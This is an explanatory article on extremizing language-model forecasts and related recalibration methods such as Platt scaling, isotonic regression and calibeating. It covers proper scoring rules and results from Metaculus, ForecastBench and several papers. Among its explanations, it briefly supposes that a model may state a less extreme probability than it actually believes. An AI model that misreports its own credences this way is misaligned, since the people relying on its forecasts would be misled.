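# Extremizing language model forecasts and what it shows about the models' probabilities

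## How forecasting bots produce probabilities and how the forecasts are scored

A forecasting bot is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate the probabilities of future events. Many bots adjust the model's probability before submitting it. One adjustment, called extremizing, uses a fixed rule to move the probability away from 50%, so that 70% might become 78% and 30% might become 22%. This often improves scores, which is surprising because the usual scoring methods reward forecasters for reporting exactly what they believe.

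### From question to submitted forecast

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a recurring tournament for bots called FutureEval. One question in the spring 2026 season was whether Anthropic, which develops Claude, would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Metaculus's analysis of that season, describes the template bot that Metaculus enters in dozens of versions. Each version uses a different model or search service, and nearly all use the same prompt.

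The bot begins with a news search, because the question is about something later than the model's training data. It pastes a summary of the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, which gives the model the role of a professional forecaster at a job interview. The prompt also contains the question, some background, today's date and the resolution criteria, meaning the exact conditions under which the answer counts as Yes. It includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. On the last line it writes a probability between 0 and 100%, called its *stated probability*, which the bot's code extracts. This number depends on the prompt as well as on the model,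 and deleting the advice about the status quo might well change it.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so running the same prompt twice can produce different probabilities. The template bot therefore runs the prompt five times and combines the answers. Each run is called a *sample*. Suppose the five samples for the Anthropic question give 55%, 62%, 70%, 72% and 81%. The median is 70% and the mean is 68%.

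The template bot submits its aggregate unchanged, but some other bots adjust theirs first. In a spring 2026 survey by Metaculus, one bot maker recommended capping forecasts to keep them from getting too close to 0% or 100%. Other bot makers had tried extremizing, and several of them had given it up. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a bot that applies statistical corrections to counter what the paper calls behavioral biases in language models.

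If the bot in the example extremizes its median of 70% and submits 78%, the change helps, because the Anthropic question resolved Yes. This isn't evidence for the rule, since any increase helps when the answer is Yes. Judging the rule requires many questions and a way to score the forecasts.

### The Brier score and the log score

The most common score, the Brier score, comes from meteorology. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it for grading weather forecasts. In its modern form for yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens and 20% to one that does not gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on the first question and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 on the second, for a Brier score of 0.065.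 Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Brier himself remarked that forecasters could not "game" the score. A line of algebra shows why. Let p be the forecaster's *credence*, its degree of belief in the event expressed as a probability, and let q be the number it reports. By its own lights, the forecaster expects a score of

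p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report does not affect p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when the report equals the credence and positive otherwise. A forecaster with a credence of 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.22 if it reports 80%, and 0.25 if it reports either 90% or 50%. The expected score is best if and only if the report matches the credence. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule with this property *strictly proper*.

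Many sensible-looking scoring rules don't reward honest reporting. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, with lower scores better, a forecaster with a credence of 70% would expect 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Extremizing would then improve every forecaster's expected score, and the improvement would need no further explanation. An improvement under the Brier score does need one, because forecasters already get their best expected score by reporting their actual credence.

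The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher log scores are better, and the maximum is 0. The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors far more heavily. If a forecaster gives 90% to something that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.81 and the log score is −2.3. At 99.9%, the Brier score is 0.998, which is less than a quarter worse, while the log score is −6.9, which is three times as bad. A wrong forecast of 100% gets a log score of minus infinity.

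Extremizing can improve a bot's average Brier score while worsening its average log score, so a claim that it helps is incomplete without specifying the score. For example, if a bot gives each event in a set a 95% probability and 97% of them happen, moving those forecasts to 98.9% slightly improves the average Brier score but worsens the average log score.

### How the bots compare with people

FutureEval uses the log score to compare bots with human professionals. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of ten leading bots into another. It picks the bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer. When a question resolves Yes, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability to the professional team's. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative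 score means the professionals did better.

In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, which means they gave roughly 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened. By spring 2026 the score was −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer 2026 season, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

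A second comparison, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, the one-sided p-value was 0.41. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with people's performance at one point in the past. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is fair, and the institute concedes that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. FutureEval avoids this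 problem because its bots and professionals forecast the same questions in the same season.

### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score measures a combination of calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% occur. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, whatever the exact probabilities are.

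Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, sort 20 questions into the same two groups, ten likely events and ten unlikely ones. Ana gives each likely event a 90% chance and each unlikely one 10%, while Ben gives them 70% and 30%. Nine of the likely events happen, and so does one of the unlikely ones. Ana and Ben rank the events identically, so they discriminate equally well, but Ana's Brier score is 0.09 and Ben's is 0.13.

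The standard way to take the score apart goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973, whom *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits with the split into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability and resolution are calculated from groups of forecasts with the same stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency with which the group's events happen. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, so it depends only on the questions.

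| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (90% and 10%) | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Ben (70% and 30%) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Ben's entire deficit is in the reliability column. He is *underconfident*, meaning that events happen more often than he says when his forecast is above 50% and less often when it is below. Someone who knew nothing about the 20 questions could correct his forecasts by changing every 70% to 90% and every 30% to 10%.

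Extremizing relabels a bot's final forecasts without regrouping them, provided the rule keeps them in order and keeps different forecasts different. It therefore leaves resolution unchanged and can change only reliability, so it can't make a bot better at telling which events will happen. The same holds for the log score, because Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score can be split in a similar way. Unlike Ana's and Ben's forecasts, real ones take many different values, and analysts have to choose how to group them. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that the exact form of the terms is still disputed half a century after Murphy's work.

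Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because the uncertainty term depends on how often the events happen. In the spring 2026 tournament, 33% of the binary questions resolved Yes, so uncertainty was 0.33 × 0.67, or about 0.22, which is also the score a bot would have received for forecasting 33% on every question. On a set where one event in ten happens, a bot that always forecast 10% would score 0.09, the same as Ana. A fair test of a correction therefore compares the same bot's scores on the same questions with and without it.

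### Log odds

Most extremizing rules work on the *log odds* of an event rather than its probability. If the probability is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 80%, for example, corresponds to odds of 4 to 1.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | −0.85 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 7 to 3 | 0.85 |
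| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |

The log odds scale is symmetric around 50% and has no upper or lower limit. It spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%, so the distance from 90% to 99% is greater than the distance from 50% to 90%.

Log odds suit forecasting because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Suppose a news report is four times as likely to appear if an event is coming than if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the report adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log odds, whatever they were before. This raises a 50% forecast to 80%, and an 80% forecast to 94%. Some bot makers also average their samples in log odds, which gives 69% for the five samples in the Anthropic example, between the mean and the median.

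The clerk corrects Ben's forecasts by multiplying their log odds by 2.6. This turns 0.85 into 2.20 and −0.85 into −2.20, so 70% becomes 90% and 30% becomes 10%. The same multiplication would turn Ana's 90% into 99.7% and worsen her score from 0.09 to about 0.10.

### The puzzle

If a forecaster expects its best score from an honest report, why should multiplying its log odds by a constant improve the score?

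Strict propriety guarantees only that a forecaster cannot *expect* to gain by reporting a probability different from its own credence, because the expectation in the algebra above uses that credence. If the credence is systematically wrong, someone else can get a better score by correcting it. The guarantee also covers one forecaster making one report, whereas a bot usually submits an average of several. It matters only if the forecaster is trying to get a good score, and the Metaculus template prompt presents the task as a job interview without mentioning a scoring rule.

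That leaves room for four explanations of why extremizing works on language models:

1. **Different evidence.** The forecasts that the bot averages rest on partly different evidence, so that together they justify a more extreme probability than their average; this is the classic reason for extremizing the forecasts of human crowds.
2. **Noise.** The samples scatter at random around the model's credence, and averaging the scattered probabilities pulls the result toward 50%.
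3. **Underconfidence.** The model's credences are themselves too close to 50%.
4. **A compressed report.** The model has a more extreme credence than the number it writes down.

An underconfident model reports what it believes, but the belief is too close to 50%, while a model that compresses its reports believes a more extreme probability than it writes down. Either could produce Ben's exact record of 70% and 30% where 90% and 10% were right, and the same multiplication would correct both. Telling them apart requires evidence beyond the forecasts and outcomes.

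## What extremizing does to a forecast

### The rule

The standard extremizing rule replaces a probability p with

q = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

The extremizing factor, a, is a positive number. Dividing q by 1 − q cancels the denominator and leaves odds of (p/(1 − p))^a. Taking logarithms then gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)).

The rule therefore multiplies the log odds by the factor *a*. A factor above 1 moves every forecast away from 50%, and a factor below 1 moves it toward 50%. The bot that turned 70% into 78% used a factor of 1.5. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) credits the formula to a 1978 paper by Karmarkar.

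*AIA Forecaster* uses a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which comes from theoretical work on combining experts' forecasts.

| Forecast | Log odds | Log odds × √3 | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.70 | 66.9% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.47 | 81.3% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.40 | 91.7% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.81 | 97.8% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 5.10 | 99.4% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 7.96 | 99.97% |

Forecasts below 50% mirror these, so 30% becomes 18.7%. The largest moves, about 12 percentage points, happen near 76% and 24%. Moves near 0% and 100% are small in percentage points but large in odds. For example, extremizing a 99% forecast cuts the stated chance of a No from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,900.

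Extremizing leaves a 50% forecast unchanged and never moves other forecasts across 50%, so it doesn't affect a score that counts only how often forecasts were on the right side of 50%. It can still make a wrong forecast worse. If an event happens after a forecast of 40%, the rule will have lowered that forecast to 33.1%. Extremizing also keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it doesn't affect measures that depend only on ranking.

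If the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, they still do after extremizing. This fails for questions with more than two answers. If three candidates each have a one-third chance of winning, the rule lowers each chance to 23%, for a total of 69%. Han and Budescu's version for several options leaves a probability of one-third unchanged when there are three options, and one-fifth when there are five.

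### When it helps

Suppose that events with a stated probability of r happen with frequency h. If the bot reports q for them instead, its average Brier score is

(q − h)² + h(1 − h).

This is the previous section's formula for a forecaster's expected score, with the actual frequency in place of the credence. Only the first term depends on the report, so moving from r to q helps if and only if h is on q's side of the midpoint between them. With a factor of √3, a forecast of 70% becomes 81.3%. The midpoint is 75.6%, so extremizing these forecasts improves the Brier score only if the events happen more often than that.

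If they happen 74% of the time, the bot is underconfident, but a factor of √3 still makes its score worse, while a factor of 1.2 would have improved it. So a failed test of one factor doesn't show that the forecasts were already extreme enough.

For the log score, the average is h ln q + (1 − h) ln(1 − q). Setting this equal to its value at r and solving for h gives the break-even frequency:

h* = ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)) / [(a − 1) × ln(r/(1 − r))].

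For forecasts above 50%, the events have to happen more often than this.

| Forecast | After √3 | Break-even frequency, Brier score | Break-even frequency, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.9% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 70% | 81.3% | 75.6% | 75.9% |
| 80% | 91.7% | 85.8% | 86.6% |
| 90% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 97.9% |

The two thresholds are close together, but unnecessary extremizing worsens the Brier score most for forecasts in the middle range and the log score more for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If a perfectly calibrated bot extremizes by √3, its Brier score worsens by 0.013 on its 70% forecasts and by 0.006 on its 90% forecasts. Its log score worsens by 0.037 at 70% and by 0.077 at 90%.

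A bot makes forecasts at many different probabilities, and a gain at one can hide a loss at another. Suppose that a bot gives 70% to 100 events, of which 80 happen, and 95% to another 100, of which 94 happen. Extremizing by √3 helps the first group and hurts the second. The average Brier score improves by 0.0035, but the average log score worsens by 0.03. Metaculus's tournament uses the log score, so a competitor who looked only at the Brier score would keep a correction that they should drop.

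### Platt scaling and the intercept

Platt scaling adds one more number to the rule:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b.

John Platt introduced the method in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose raw scores are not probabilities. The slope a has the same effect as the extremizing factor. The intercept b multiplies the odds of Yes by e^b in every forecast. Analysts usually fit both by logistic regression, which chooses the pair that would have given the best average log score on past questions. Gupta and Ramdas (2023) explain in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* that a slope above 1 corrects underconfidence and a slope between 0 and 1 corrects overconfidence. A positive intercept corrects forecasts that lean too far toward No, and a negative one corrects those that lean too far toward Yes.

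An appendix to *AIA Forecaster* proves that extremizing is Platt scaling with no intercept. For a single forecast, dividing the top and bottom of the extremizing formula by p^a gives

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × ln(p/(1 − p)))),

which is Platt's formula with b = 0. Putting a constant d in front of p^a, both above and below the line, adds ln d to the log odds, so it has the same effect as an intercept.

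The appendix extends the result to bots that combine several forecasts. Averaging the forecasts' log odds and multiplying the average by a is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds and applying Platt scaling with slope a and no intercept. The equivalence depends on averaging the log odds. For the five samples on the Anthropic question, this average corresponds to a probability of 69%, which multiplying the log odds by √3 raises to 79.6%. The samples' arithmetic mean of 68% would become 78.7%, and their median of 70% would become 81.3%.

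*AIA Forecaster* uses "Platt scaling" to mean extremizing with a fixed coefficient of √3 and no intercept. Elsewhere the term usually means fitting both the coefficient and the intercept, in which case an improved score need not come from extremizing.

A third hypothetical forecaster, Cleo, gives 80% to 60 events, of which 40 happen, and 50% to another 60, of which 20 happen. Her log odds are 1.39 and 0, and they should have been 0.69 and −0.69. The fitted slope is exactly 1 and the intercept is −0.69, which halves the odds of Yes in every forecast. Her Brier score improves from 0.245 to 0.222. Extremizing by √3 would have worsened it to 0.267. Cleo leans toward Yes, and moving her forecasts away from 50% does not correct that lean.

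The same ambiguity affects published results. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), fitted Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four models that had no task-specific training by 0.077 to 0.102, and hardly changed how well they ranked the cases. Slopes above 1, slopes below 1 or intercepts alone could each produce improvements that large. To attribute them to extremizing, one has to look at the fitted slopes and refit the Platt scaling without the intercept.

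A lean toward Yes can also look just like underconfidence when no forecasts are above 50%. Suppose Cleo gives only forecasts of 20% and 40%, still with twice the odds of Yes that she should. The events then happen 11% and 25% of the time. Extremizing by √3 lowers her forecasts to 8.3% and 33.1%, which improves her Brier score in both groups, even though her only fault is leaning toward Yes. This matters for bots because question sets are often lopsided. For example, only a third of the binary questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament resolved Yes. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which applies the same regression to prediction-market prices, treats a slope above 1 as underconfidence when the intercept is close to zero.

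The intercept also determines which forecast extremizing leaves unchanged. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes extremizing as moving a forecast away from a prior probability, which need not be 50%. In log odds, moving away from a prior π by a factor of a is Platt scaling with an intercept of (1 − a) × ln(π/(1 − π)). If the prior is 33% and the factor is √3, the intercept is 0.52, and a forecast of 40% rises to 45.4%. The symmetric rule, with the same factor, lowers that forecast to 33.1%.

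### Fixed and fitted factors

A bot maker can choose the factor in advance or fit it to resolved questions. A factor chosen in advance can't overfit, but it may be wrong for the bot. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), applying a factor of √3 to the averages of several forecasts worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

Fitting can tailor the factor to the bot, and the result can be below 1. Han and Budescu cite a study of a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which the best factor was usually above 1 but sometimes below it. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) points out that fitting on the log odds can leave already calibrated forecasts unchanged, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

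A factor fitted to past outcomes is partly fitted to luck. Han and Budescu illustrate their method with two experts who forecast euro-area inflation for 2001. The best factor is 0.62 for one and 3.91 for the other. Each fit uses a single outcome, so these factors reflect how one forecast turned out and are little help in adjusting the expert's next one. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises a similar concern about human crowds, since choosing the factor gives the analyst an extra degree of freedom.

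The usual safeguard is to fit on some questions and score on others, but the two groups must not share questions. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, leaves out one forecast at a time and fits on the rest, which can include forecasts on the same question for other dates. Murphy warns that this may make the results optimistic. The fitting questions also have to resemble the new ones. On one set of ForecastBench questions, the Brier score in *AIA Forecaster* was 0.1071 with Platt scaling fitted to other questions from the set and 0.1076 with the fixed √3, which needs no fitting. The score was worse, at 0.1104, with parameters fitted to an older benchmark.

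One correction for all questions may also be too simple. Murphy fits a separate intercept for each source of questions, because the bot tends to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a statistics database. In the bot's main configuration, though, a simple statistical model produces the DBnomics forecasts without the language model, so their underconfidence may not be evidence about language models. Separate intercepts also shift each source's forecasts toward Yes or toward No instead of stretching them around 50%. They can change the ranking of the forecasts too, because two questions with the same original forecast can end up with different ones. *CaliPPer* (2026), a paper on predicting molecular binding, varies the slope and intercept between cases to improve the ranking, which ordinary Platt scaling can't do.

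### Isotonic regression

Platt scaling assumes that the errors follow a particular curve with two adjustable numbers. Suppose a bot is underconfident at 30% and 70% but overconfident at 5% and 95%. Its middle forecasts need to move away from 50% and its extreme ones toward 50%. Platt scaling can't do both because it applies the same slope to every forecast.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher forecast should never get a lower corrected value. The method sorts past forecasts from lowest to highest, calculates how often the answer was Yes at each level, and merges neighboring levels wherever those frequencies are out of order. Suppose a bot made equal numbers of forecasts at 60%, 70% and 80%, and the events happened 55%, 75% and 65% of the time. The 60% forecasts become 55%. The frequencies for the other two levels are out of order, so the method merges them and corrects both to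 70%, the average of 75% and 65%.

Merging the bot's 70% and 80% forecasts erases the distinction between them, which may have been informative. If none of the events in a small group happened, the group's corrected forecast becomes 0%, and the log score gives an infinite penalty if even one later event with that forecast happens. Corrected forecasts can also cross 50%, as they can with an intercept, so accuracy at that threshold may change.

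The extra flexibility requires more data. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared the two methods on a range of classifiers in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005), which Gupta and Ramdas cite as evidence that Platt scaling is effective when there are few outcomes to learn from. The forecasting results fit this pattern. On the ForecastBench questions above, isotonic regression scored 0.1097 when fitted to the same set, worse than both fitted Platt scaling and the fixed √3. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compares the methods on 4,974 questions, using probabilities that did not come from a language model, and isotonic regression was slightly better, at 0.07556 against 0.07573. For a bot maker with a few hundred resolved questions, a method with one or two parameters is probably enough.

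### Recalibrating without losing expertise

None of these corrections shows how much a forecaster's record can improve when nobody knows what is wrong with it. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a general answer. It divides the Brier score into a calibration score, which is the reliability term from the previous section, and a refinement score, which is uncertainty minus resolution. The refinement score reflects expertise, meaning how well the forecaster sorts events into groups, and changing the probability given to a group doesn't affect it. For example, if it rained on 40% of the days that a forecaster put at 70%, changing every 70% to 40% removes the calibration error and keeps the same days grouped together.

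That correction uses hindsight, since nobody knows the 40% until the days are over. Foster and Hart show how to do without it. Whenever the forecaster gives a number, replace it with the frequency of Yes on the previous occasions when the forecaster gave that number. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score of the corrected forecasts exceeds the original refinement score by at most

(N/t) × (1 + ln(t/N)),

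where t is the number of questions and N is the number of different forecasts in use. If N stays fixed, this excess shrinks to zero as questions accumulate. In the long run the corrected forecasts beat the original ones by the whole calibration score, which Foster and Hart call *calibeating*. The guarantee makes no assumptions about the forecaster or the events, and it holds even if an adversary picks both to defeat the method.

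Such a strong guarantee takes a lot of data. Ben, the forecaster who said 70% and 30% when 90% and 10% were right, uses two numbers and has a calibration score of 0.04. The maximum excess falls below 0.04 after about 300 questions. For a bot that uses 100 different percentages, the same calculation gives about 15,000. These are worst cases, and the method would normally need far fewer questions, but they show why bot makers prefer a formula with one or two parameters. Gupta and Ramdas combine the approaches by applying Platt scaling first and then sorting the results into ten ranges. A forecast between 70% and 80% then becomes 85% if events with earlier forecasts in that range happened 85% of the time.

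The result doesn't automatically extend to other scores. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives an example in which one set of forecasts calibeats another under the Brier score but not under a different proper score. Foster and Hart's simple method of using past frequencies still works for proper scores that never change too abruptly with the forecast. The log score isn't one of them, because a past frequency of 0% or 100% can lead to an infinite penalty. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the guarantee for the log score by keeping the corrected forecasts away from 0% and 100%.

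The method uses the original forecasts only to sort the questions into groups. Foster and Hart note that the correction would work equally well if a forecaster announced "a red day" instead of a probability. It would fix Ben's record whether his 70% was what he believed, a cautious version of it, or a code word.

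## How much extremizing has improved language model forecasts

In published tests, multiplying a bot's log odds by a fixed factor has changed its Brier score by a few percent. The score improved by about 5% in one test and got 2% worse in a later test that used the same factor with a newer model. Corrections that also fit an intercept have produced larger gains, but the largest of these seem to come mostly from adjusting for the fact that the answer is usually No, which is a different problem from forecasts being too close to 50%.

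### A 5% gain on ForecastBench

The most detailed test of a fixed factor is in *AIA Forecaster*, which describes a bot built by a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater. The bot used OpenAI's o3 model to forecast 498 ForecastBench questions as of July 2024 in a *backtest*, a test on questions that have already resolved, with later information withheld from the model. It ran ten times on each question, searching the news and writing a probability each time. The average of the ten was the uncorrected forecast.

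| Correction | Brier score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | |
| Factor of √3 | 0.1076 | −5.6% |
| Factor of √3 on the average log odds | 0.1085 | −4.8% |
| Platt scaling, fitted to the same question set | 0.1071 | −6.1% |
| Platt scaling, fitted to an older question set | 0.1104 | −3.2% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to the same question set | 0.1097 | −3.8% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to an older question set | 0.1134 | −0.5% |

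Only the two √3 rows measure the effect of extremizing alone. In the rows fitted to the same question set, the parameters for each question are estimated from all the other questions.

The gain of 5.6% may be slightly too high. The complete bot also has a supervisor, which looks for disagreements among the ten runs, searches for facts that might settle them, and replaces the average if its confidence in the new forecast is high. The supervisor alone lowers the score to 0.1125. The complete bot, with the supervisor and the √3 correction, scores 0.1076, the same as the figure in the table. If that figure does include the supervisor, extremizing accounts for 0.0049 of the 0.0064 improvement, or a gain of about 4%. The 0.1085 in the next row can't include the supervisor, because the method needs the ten separate forecasts, but that method also averages log odds instead of probabilities. A gain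 of 4% to 6% is a fair summary.

Extremizing takes only one line of arithmetic, but it improved the score more than averaging ten runs did on the same questions. Averaging improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140 and took ten times as much computing as a single run. Searching the news helped more than averaging, improving the score from 0.1230 to 0.1140.

Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. A factor of √3 moves forecasts in these ranges the furthest. Moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves the Brier score by only 0.00002. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether the bot's 95% should have been 99%, which matters most under the log score.

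With hindsight, the best factor for the bot was 2.27, which turns 70% into 87% and 90% into 99.3%. It was only modestly better than √3, so the data don't clearly favor one factor over the other, even though they turn a 90% forecast into very different odds.

There is also a question of luck. If a correction changes a forecast from p to q, the effect on the squared error depends on the outcome, and the effects of a Yes and a No differ by 2(q − p). If the event happens with frequency h, the standard deviation of the effect is therefore

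2|q − p| × √(h(1 − h)).

With a factor of √3, the standard deviation of the change in score on a single question is about 0.10 for a 70% forecast and 0.04 for a 90% forecast. Over 498 independent questions, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.004 if every forecast were 70% or 30%, and 0.002 if every forecast were 90% or 10%. The measured gain is therefore between one and four standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many ForecastBench questions ask about prices or statistics on the same dates, and their outcomes tend to be correlated.

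### A loss with the same factor

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, which shares an author with *AIA Forecaster*, tried the factor of √3 again in 2026. Its bot used GPT-5.1 with web search to answer 243 prediction market questions and 1,344 dataset questions from ForecastBench releases between May and July 2026. Dataset questions ask, for example, whether a stock price will be higher on a later date. Extremizing worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

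By the same rough calculation, the standard error here is between 0.001 and 0.003, so the loss is about one or two standard errors and could be due to chance. But this test certainly did not repeat the earlier 5% gain, and several differences between the tests could explain why.

The most likely explanation is that the new test extremized single runs. An appendix describes the corrected forecasts as ensemble means, but the uncorrected score of 0.1517 comes from one run per question. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417. Single runs contain random errors that averaging partly removes, and extremizing a forecast that is too high by chance makes its error worse. The published results don't include a score for the ten-run average extremized by √3, which would interest bot makers more.

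The tests also used different questions and instructions. Only 76 of the 498 questions in the earlier test came from prediction markets, whereas the new test gives market questions half the weight. GPT-5.1 was told in its prompt that its score would depend on accuracy, with the Brier score as an example, and that the scoring penalizes overconfidence. This warning would probably make the model more cautious, and extremizing more useful, so the prompt is not an obvious explanation for the loss.

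Other results in the paper suggest that no correction using only the probabilities themselves would have improved these forecasts much. Multiplying every probability by a constant below 1, which moves all the forecasts toward No, improved the score slightly, to 0.1498. Pulling each forecast toward the average for a group of logically related questions instead improved it to 0.1503.

The paper's main method trains a small language model to revise the forecasts after reading the bot's reasoning on each question and on related ones, which lowered the score to 0.1375. A version trained without the reasoning still saw the questions and the probabilities, so it could have learned to extremize if that improved the score. It reached only 0.1476, an improvement of 2.7%, compared with 9.3% with the reasoning. Recalibration alone might achieve more than 2.7%, because the training also rewarded logical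 consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. Still, most of the available improvement required knowing which forecasts were wrong.

### What fitted corrections measure

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, report much larger gains. They asked seven language models for probabilities on questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. They fitted Platt scaling to 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026.

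| Model | Brier score before | Brier score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.170 | 0.145 | 77.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.169 | 0.144 | 77.1% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.174 | 0.138 | 76.4% | 82.5% |
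| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 75.0% | 82.3% |

Accuracy here is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, which extremizing alone can't change. Accuracy rose for every model, so the correction must also have done something else.

In the test set, 83% of the questions resolved No. A bot that always answered No would therefore be 83% accurate, and one that always gave Yes a 17% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.14. Before the correction, all seven models did worse than that constant forecast. Afterward, their accuracies were all within a percentage point of 83%, and only Claude Sonnet 4 had a clearly better Brier score than the constant forecast. Most of the improvement seems to have come from moving the models' forecasts toward No, the usual answer. Dai and colleagues describe the original forecasts as overconfident, whereas extremizing corrects underconfidence.

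Their version of Platt scaling also differs from the standard one for forecasts. It multiplies the probability itself by a slope, adds an intercept, and converts the result to a probability as if it were log odds. For example, with a slope of 6 and an intercept of −3, 70% becomes 77%, but 95% becomes 94% and 100% becomes 95%. Because this moves moderate forecasts away from 50% but extreme ones toward it, the results can't be expressed as a single extremizing factor.

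The correction did not transfer well to another platform. On 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, it worsened Qwen3 32B's score from 0.238 to 0.251, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. Qwen3 8B's score stayed at 0.258. A correction that had mostly learned how often Metaculus and Polymarket questions resolve No would probably fail on questions with a different mix of answers.

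Platt scaling also didn't help Future-as-a-label-32B, a version of Qwen3 32B that its developers had already trained on the outcomes of forecasting questions, with the log score as the reward. Its Brier score was 0.137 before scaling and 0.138 after. But scaling still improved OpenForecaster-8B's Brier score from 0.157 to 0.141, even though its developers had trained it on forecasting questions with rewards for accuracy and a good Brier score.

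A further experiment by Dai and colleagues shows how a lopsided question set can make extremizing look useful. They trained a separate correction model partly on human forecasts and tried distorting those forecasts first. Increasing each human forecast's distance from 50% by half changed the Brier score of the corrected Claude forecasts from 0.126 to 0.125, and so did lowering every human forecast by 10 percentage points. Both differences are within the variation between training runs, but Dai and colleagues' explanation applies more widely. When most answers are No, most forecasts are below 50%, and a rule that moves them away from 50% usually moves them toward the right answer.

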